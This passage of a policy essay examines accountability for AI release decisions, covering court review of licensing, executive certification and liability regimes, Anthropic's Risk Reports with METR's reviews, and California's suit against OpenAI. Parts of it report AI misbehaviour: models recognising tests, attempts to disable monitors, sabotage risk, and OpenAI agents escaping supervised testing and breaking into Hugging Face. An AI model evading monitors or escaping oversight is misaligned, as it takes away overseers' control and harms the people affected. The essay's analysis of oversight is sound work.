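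Once the rule has survived a legal challenge, applying it is mostly a question of fact. If a company says its model scored 66 and the regulator recorded 71, a judge can check the test log. The rule also protects the company from being treated worse than a rival with the same score.

If the law sets no number and the official refuses a licence because the residual risk is "unacceptable", the company can still sue. The judge will ask whether the official considered the right evidence, dealt with the main objections and gave reasons that make sense, but she won't decide how dangerous the model is. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. An official who writes a careful refusal will usually win, even if the judge would have approved the model.

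An AI developer that relied on a licensing office's informal advice could still be refused a licence and lose in court, as makers of flavoured e-cigarettes did. The FDA had told e-cigarette makers that they probably would not need long-term studies to get their products approved. It then refused flavoured products from companies that had no such studies or similarly strong evidence. The companies argued that the FDA had changed its requirements after they applied. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that claim, finding the refusals consistent enough with the agency's earlier guidance.

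Winning in court may not help a company much either. A court that finds a refusal badly reasoned normally sends it back to the agency, which can refuse again with better reasons, and by then the model may be a year old. Even this limited review depends on which law the official uses. Congress exempted export controls, the basis of the June order against Anthropic, from most of the Administrative Procedure Act.

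The people a model might harm have less access to the courts than the company that wants to sell it. A developer whose application fails can easily show the injury needed to sue, but someone who fears a future cyberattack usually can't. In 2024 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to the FDA's decisions to relax its rules on the abortion drug mifepristone because the doctors who sued could not show that the decisions harmed them. And in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), it held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. If the Commerce Secretary examined a dangerous model and chose to do nothing, there might be nobody who could get a court to review that decision.

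Licensing officials would therefore expect to be sued for wrongly refusing a model, but usually not for wrongly approving one. That could push them towards approval, counteracting their fear of being blamed for a disaster. Congress could reduce this imbalance by requiring written reasons for approvals as well as refusals, and by letting state attorneys general challenge both. The July FRONTIER text already lets state attorneys general receive safety reports and sue developers. Letting them sue over a careless approval would be a small addition, though a state would still have to convince a court that the approval had harmed it.

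## Checking the people who decide

When a company approves its own release, a court will rarely review the decision. Any check has to come from the company's staff and directors, from outsiders it lets in, or from a lawsuit after something has gone wrong.

### What makes a judgment answerable

Suppose a safety officer approves a model because she expects its filters to stop nearly every attacker, and six months later a criminal gets past them. To tell whether she was careless or unlucky, an investigator has to know that the decision was hers, what reasons she recorded at the time, and whether any colleague disagreed. The investigator also needs the power to see those records and the expertise to understand them. If she ignored a clear warning, she should lose something, such as her bonus or her job. Otherwise, the next officer will have little reason to be more careful.

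The penalty should be for carelessness rather than bad results, because a few results don't show much about how well someone decides. A reckless officer who approves ten models, each with a 3 percent chance of causing serious harm, has a 74 percent chance of a clean record (0.97^10). A careful officer who accepts only a 1 percent risk each time may still see her first model cause serious harm. A company that looked only at results could easily promote the reckless officer over the careful one.

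It also matters when people learn that they will have to explain themselves. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that it makes people think more self-critically mainly when they know about it before forming an opinion, don't know what their audience wants to hear, and expect questions about how they reasoned. People who have to justify a decision they have already made tend to look for arguments in its favour.

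A fixed rule makes a breach easy to prove, but it also gives everyone an excuse when a release that followed the rule causes harm. If a model scores 66 against a danger threshold of 70 and later helps someone cause an epidemic, the chief executive can truthfully say that the model was below the threshold. The person who chose 70 may have left the company years ago. Anthropic could have sold Claude Mythos Preview to the public in April 2026 and correctly claimed that it had followed its policy, which had no threshold for cyberattacks. One remedy is to make the person who signs off on a release vouch for the release itself, with staying below the thresholds as only part of the evidence.

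Committees weaken responsibility in a different way. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others could hear it. If five real listeners each had an independent 31 percent chance of helping, the chance that at least one would help would be 84 percent (1 − 0.69^5), almost the same as for one person alone.

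Five reviewers may provide no more protection than one if each expects a colleague to raise the alarm, and it is harder to tell afterwards which of them should have spoken up. A company can reduce this problem by making each reviewer vouch for a particular part of the evidence and by recording how each one voted.

### Right for weak reasons

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend, were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It admitted, among other limitations, that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed. It also included a review by Anthropic's own model, Claude, of the assessment. Such a review may catch errors, but it can't count as independent when the question is whether Claude can be trusted.

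On October 20, the evaluation group METR gave its opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

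A company can judge today's model correctly with a method that will fail on the next one. Suppose the company can use a weak or a strong set of alignment tests. Safe models pass either set 95 percent of the time, while dangerous models pass the weak set 80 percent of the time and the strong set 10 percent. Suppose also that, before testing, this year's model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous because its capabilities are limited, and next year's more capable model has a 30 percent chance.

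| | Chance of danger before testing | After passing the weak tests | After passing the strong tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year's model | 5% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Next year's model | 30% | 27% | 4.3% |

With the weak tests, the company would be right to call this year's model probably safe, but the tests would have contributed almost nothing to that conclusion. If the company then trusted the tests because their result was correct, it would release a model next year with a 27 percent chance of being dangerous. Limited capability is a good reason to think a model is safe, but that reason gets weaker with each new generation of models.

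METR had made a similar criticism earlier in the year. In March, METR (2026) questioned both the reasoning in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and whether the alignment tests were sensitive enough. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

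METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic about Opus 4.6 if Anthropic's public report had been the only evidence. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the release, including METR's own test results and the fact that nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. The people who approved the release were therefore right partly for reasons that nobody could have given them at the time. The review had some effect, because METR expected Anthropic to update the public report in response.

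A written assessment also lets a company catch its own mistakes. Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to disclose noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the last one. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the August report did so and downgraded Anthropic's February verdict. The filters had been off for 11 months. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing something so embarrassing. But the policy doesn't state any consequence for executives who approve an assessment that turns out to be wrong.

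### How Anthropic arranges its own checks

Anthropic must commission a full external review if a Risk Report covers a model past Anthropic's threshold for automated research and the public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is past that threshold. If either condition isn't met, a review is voluntary unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. According to Anthropic's policy log, the Trust gained that power in April 2026. The reviews it asks for may be private.

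Anthropic chooses the reviewer. It must consult its board, and since April the Trust has had to approve the choice. Reviewers must have experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and no financial interest in Anthropic. The people who do the review, and their managers, can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works at Anthropic.

The reviewer receives a nearly complete version of the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The comments must cover the evidence, the reasoning, and whether Anthropic was right to keep parts of the report from the public. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally made their decision by then. Lerner and Tetlock's findings suggest that the review would do more good if it came before the decision. Anthropic says it will try to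 finish future reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report, but the reviewer still could not block a release.

METR wrote its October review on weaker terms. It saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, though it used neither power. By then, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced a more ambitious arrangement, in which a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its results.

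METR's first reports from an assessment with deeper access show both the value and the limits of that access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Outsiders with less access would have struggled to reach that opinion. But in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is fair, but it leaves readers relying on METR's judgment about evidence that METR itself considered open to several interpretations.

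Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for readers to rely on it in this way. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and AI company employees, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to give up the audit. Gyges also objects that METR is too small and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. A bank can't remove the supervisors whom regulators place inside it, though Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to those supervisors.

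METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reasoning in public, which is better evidence of METR's candour than any rule about housemates. But it has agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk in all three of its reviews since May, so its independence has not yet been tested in the hardest case, telling Anthropic to withdraw a profitable model. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because a reviewer that needs the company's permission has to consider whether it will get it next time.

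A more basic problem, according to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), is that auditors have little that is definite to check. Companies rarely make precise claims about the risk of losing control of their models, and nobody has a settled way to measure it. Cotra thinks talk of auditing is premature given the state of the science. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that developers state their safety claims explicitly so that evaluators can try to disprove them. For example, an outsider can test the claim that "our monitor catches 95 percent of attempts to disable it", but not the claim that "risk is low".

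OpenAI has begun a similar programme. It signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as an employee.

Anthropic also commissions a third party roughly once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It could establish that the right two people approved a Risk Report and promptly sent it to the board, but it would not assess whether they should have approved it. A company that followed its procedures could therefore pass every year despite repeatedly making poor judgments.

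Anthropic's reporting system for employees has a similar gap. The company must promptly tell its board about a confirmed breach of the policy that involves a material safety risk, but it can choose whether to tell the public. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and can choose someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer to receive the report. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, the possible recipients must include a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter.

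AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, notes that the system covers only breaches of the scaling policy and leaves other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not published. An employee who thinks the chief executive read all the evidence and reached a reckless conclusion may have no breach to report, because the policy gives that decision to the chief executive. She could still object in the internal feedback on the Risk Report, which goes to the board, or speak publicly. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns.

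Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. They differ from Anthropic's voluntary reviews mainly in that only legislators or a court could release the company from them, whereas it could drop the reviews by changing its own policy, as it dropped its promise to pause. But the state's required auditors will also face Cotra's problem if a company's framework promises only "appropriate" safeguards.

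### Executives who sign personally

Financial regulators have tried to make particular people answerable for what large companies do. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so the auditor had a lot to lose by objecting. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also made the chief executive and chief financial officer of every public company sign the company's accounts.

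The two executives certify that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in the company's controls. They also certify that the accounts "fairly present" its finances. The Securities and Exchange Commission has explained that this means more than following accounting rules, so an executive can't defend misleading accounts just by showing that each entry was technically allowed. Likewise, an AI executive who had to certify that a release was acceptably safe would need to show more than that the model had not met a threshold.

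Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report faces up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if they did so wilfully. But prosecutors have to prove what the executive knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the act. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to fraud, but Scrushy maintained that they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Many executives now make their subordinates sign certificates too, which can expose problems but also gives the executives someone to blame.

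Studies of certification have had mixed results. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues found that share prices hardly reacted when large companies first certified their accounts in 2002. Beverly Hirtle found that the shares of bank holding companies did rise, perhaps because outsiders find it hard to see inside a bank. AI companies are more like banks in this respect, so outsiders might learn something useful from a signed certification.

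Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys reported in 2008 that after the act, companies relied less on accounting choices to adjust their profits and more on business decisions, such as cutting research spending. Leonce Bargeron and colleagues found that American companies took fewer risks after the act than British and Canadian ones. Neither study can separate the effect of the signature from that of the rest of the law. Reducing risk-taking would be part of the aim at a company releasing dangerous models, even if it may be a loss for an ordinary business.

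Britain went further after the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Since 2016, every senior manager at a bank has needed regulators' approval and a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Managers can therefore be punished for carelessness, which the American criminal penalties do not cover. The original law would have required managers to prove that they had taken such steps, but in 2016 Parliament put the burden of proof on regulators instead.

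The most relevant case for AI is the bank TSB's launch of a new computer system in April 2018. The system failed so badly that up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million. They also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that TSB managed its main technology supplier properly. An AI company's chief executive who accepts a safety team's assurances without asking what they are based on makes a similar mistake. But regulators fined Abarca five years after the launch, and his fine was far smaller than the bank's.

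In 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the British system, published an evaluation in which around 95 percent of the firms surveyed said the system had improved individual behaviour. Banks have an incentive to answer their regulator favourably, and punishments have been too rare to show much about whether the system deters misconduct. In one of the best-known cases, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, but he kept his job.

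Personal liability can also make people protect themselves at others' expense. Lawyers advise senior bankers to keep records proving that they took reasonable steps, which may or may not improve their decisions. The problem is clearer among doctors. In a survey of 824 Pennsylvania specialists published in 2005, 93 percent admitted to practising defensive medicine, for example by ordering unnecessary tests. An AI executive who fears liability might similarly commission many reports that change nothing, or tell staff not to put doubts in writing. Penalising executives for ignoring recorded objections encourages them to keep objections off the record, unless that is punishable too.

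| | Who is named? | Are reasons recorded? | Who reviews the decision? | Is there a personal penalty for carelessness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Two roles | Yes | Board, Trust and some outside reviewers | None stated |
| OpenAI's release of Astra | "Leadership" | Yes, with a public summary | Board | None stated |
| Sarbanes-Oxley certificates | Two executives, who sign | A standard statement | Auditors and regulators | Prison only for knowing falsehood |
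| UK senior managers | One manager for each area | Managers usually keep their own records | Regulators | Fine or ban |

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised closely supervised testing but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it broke its own policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident.

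The suit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, along with 100 unknown defendants listed as "Does", but no executives. California plaintiffs often include such placeholders in case they identify somebody later, so an executive could still become a defendant. The plaintiffs blame an "internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety. That may be accurate, but it does not identify anyone who could be disciplined for deciding to continue the tests after the warnings in June.

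The financial penalty depends on how a court counts violations. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 for each one. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If the court instead found that OpenAI had misled a million users and counted each user as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants an injunction, which could matter more than the penalty if it changed how OpenAI runs its tests.

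Shareholders can sometimes sue the people in charge. In 2021 a Delaware judge let Boeing investors sue the company's directors for failing to oversee the safety of the 737 MAX. The directors settled for $237.5 million, but insurers paid. Lawsuits also come too late for the worst cases, because a company that had helped cause a pandemic could not pay for the damage.

The California suit may help accountability most by forcing OpenAI to produce evidence. OpenAI's technical report on the break-in omitted nearly all of its employees' reasoning, and Bonta complains that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If the case goes ahead, his lawyers can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over internal messages and can question employees under oath. They could learn who knew about the June warnings and who had the authority to stop the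 tests.
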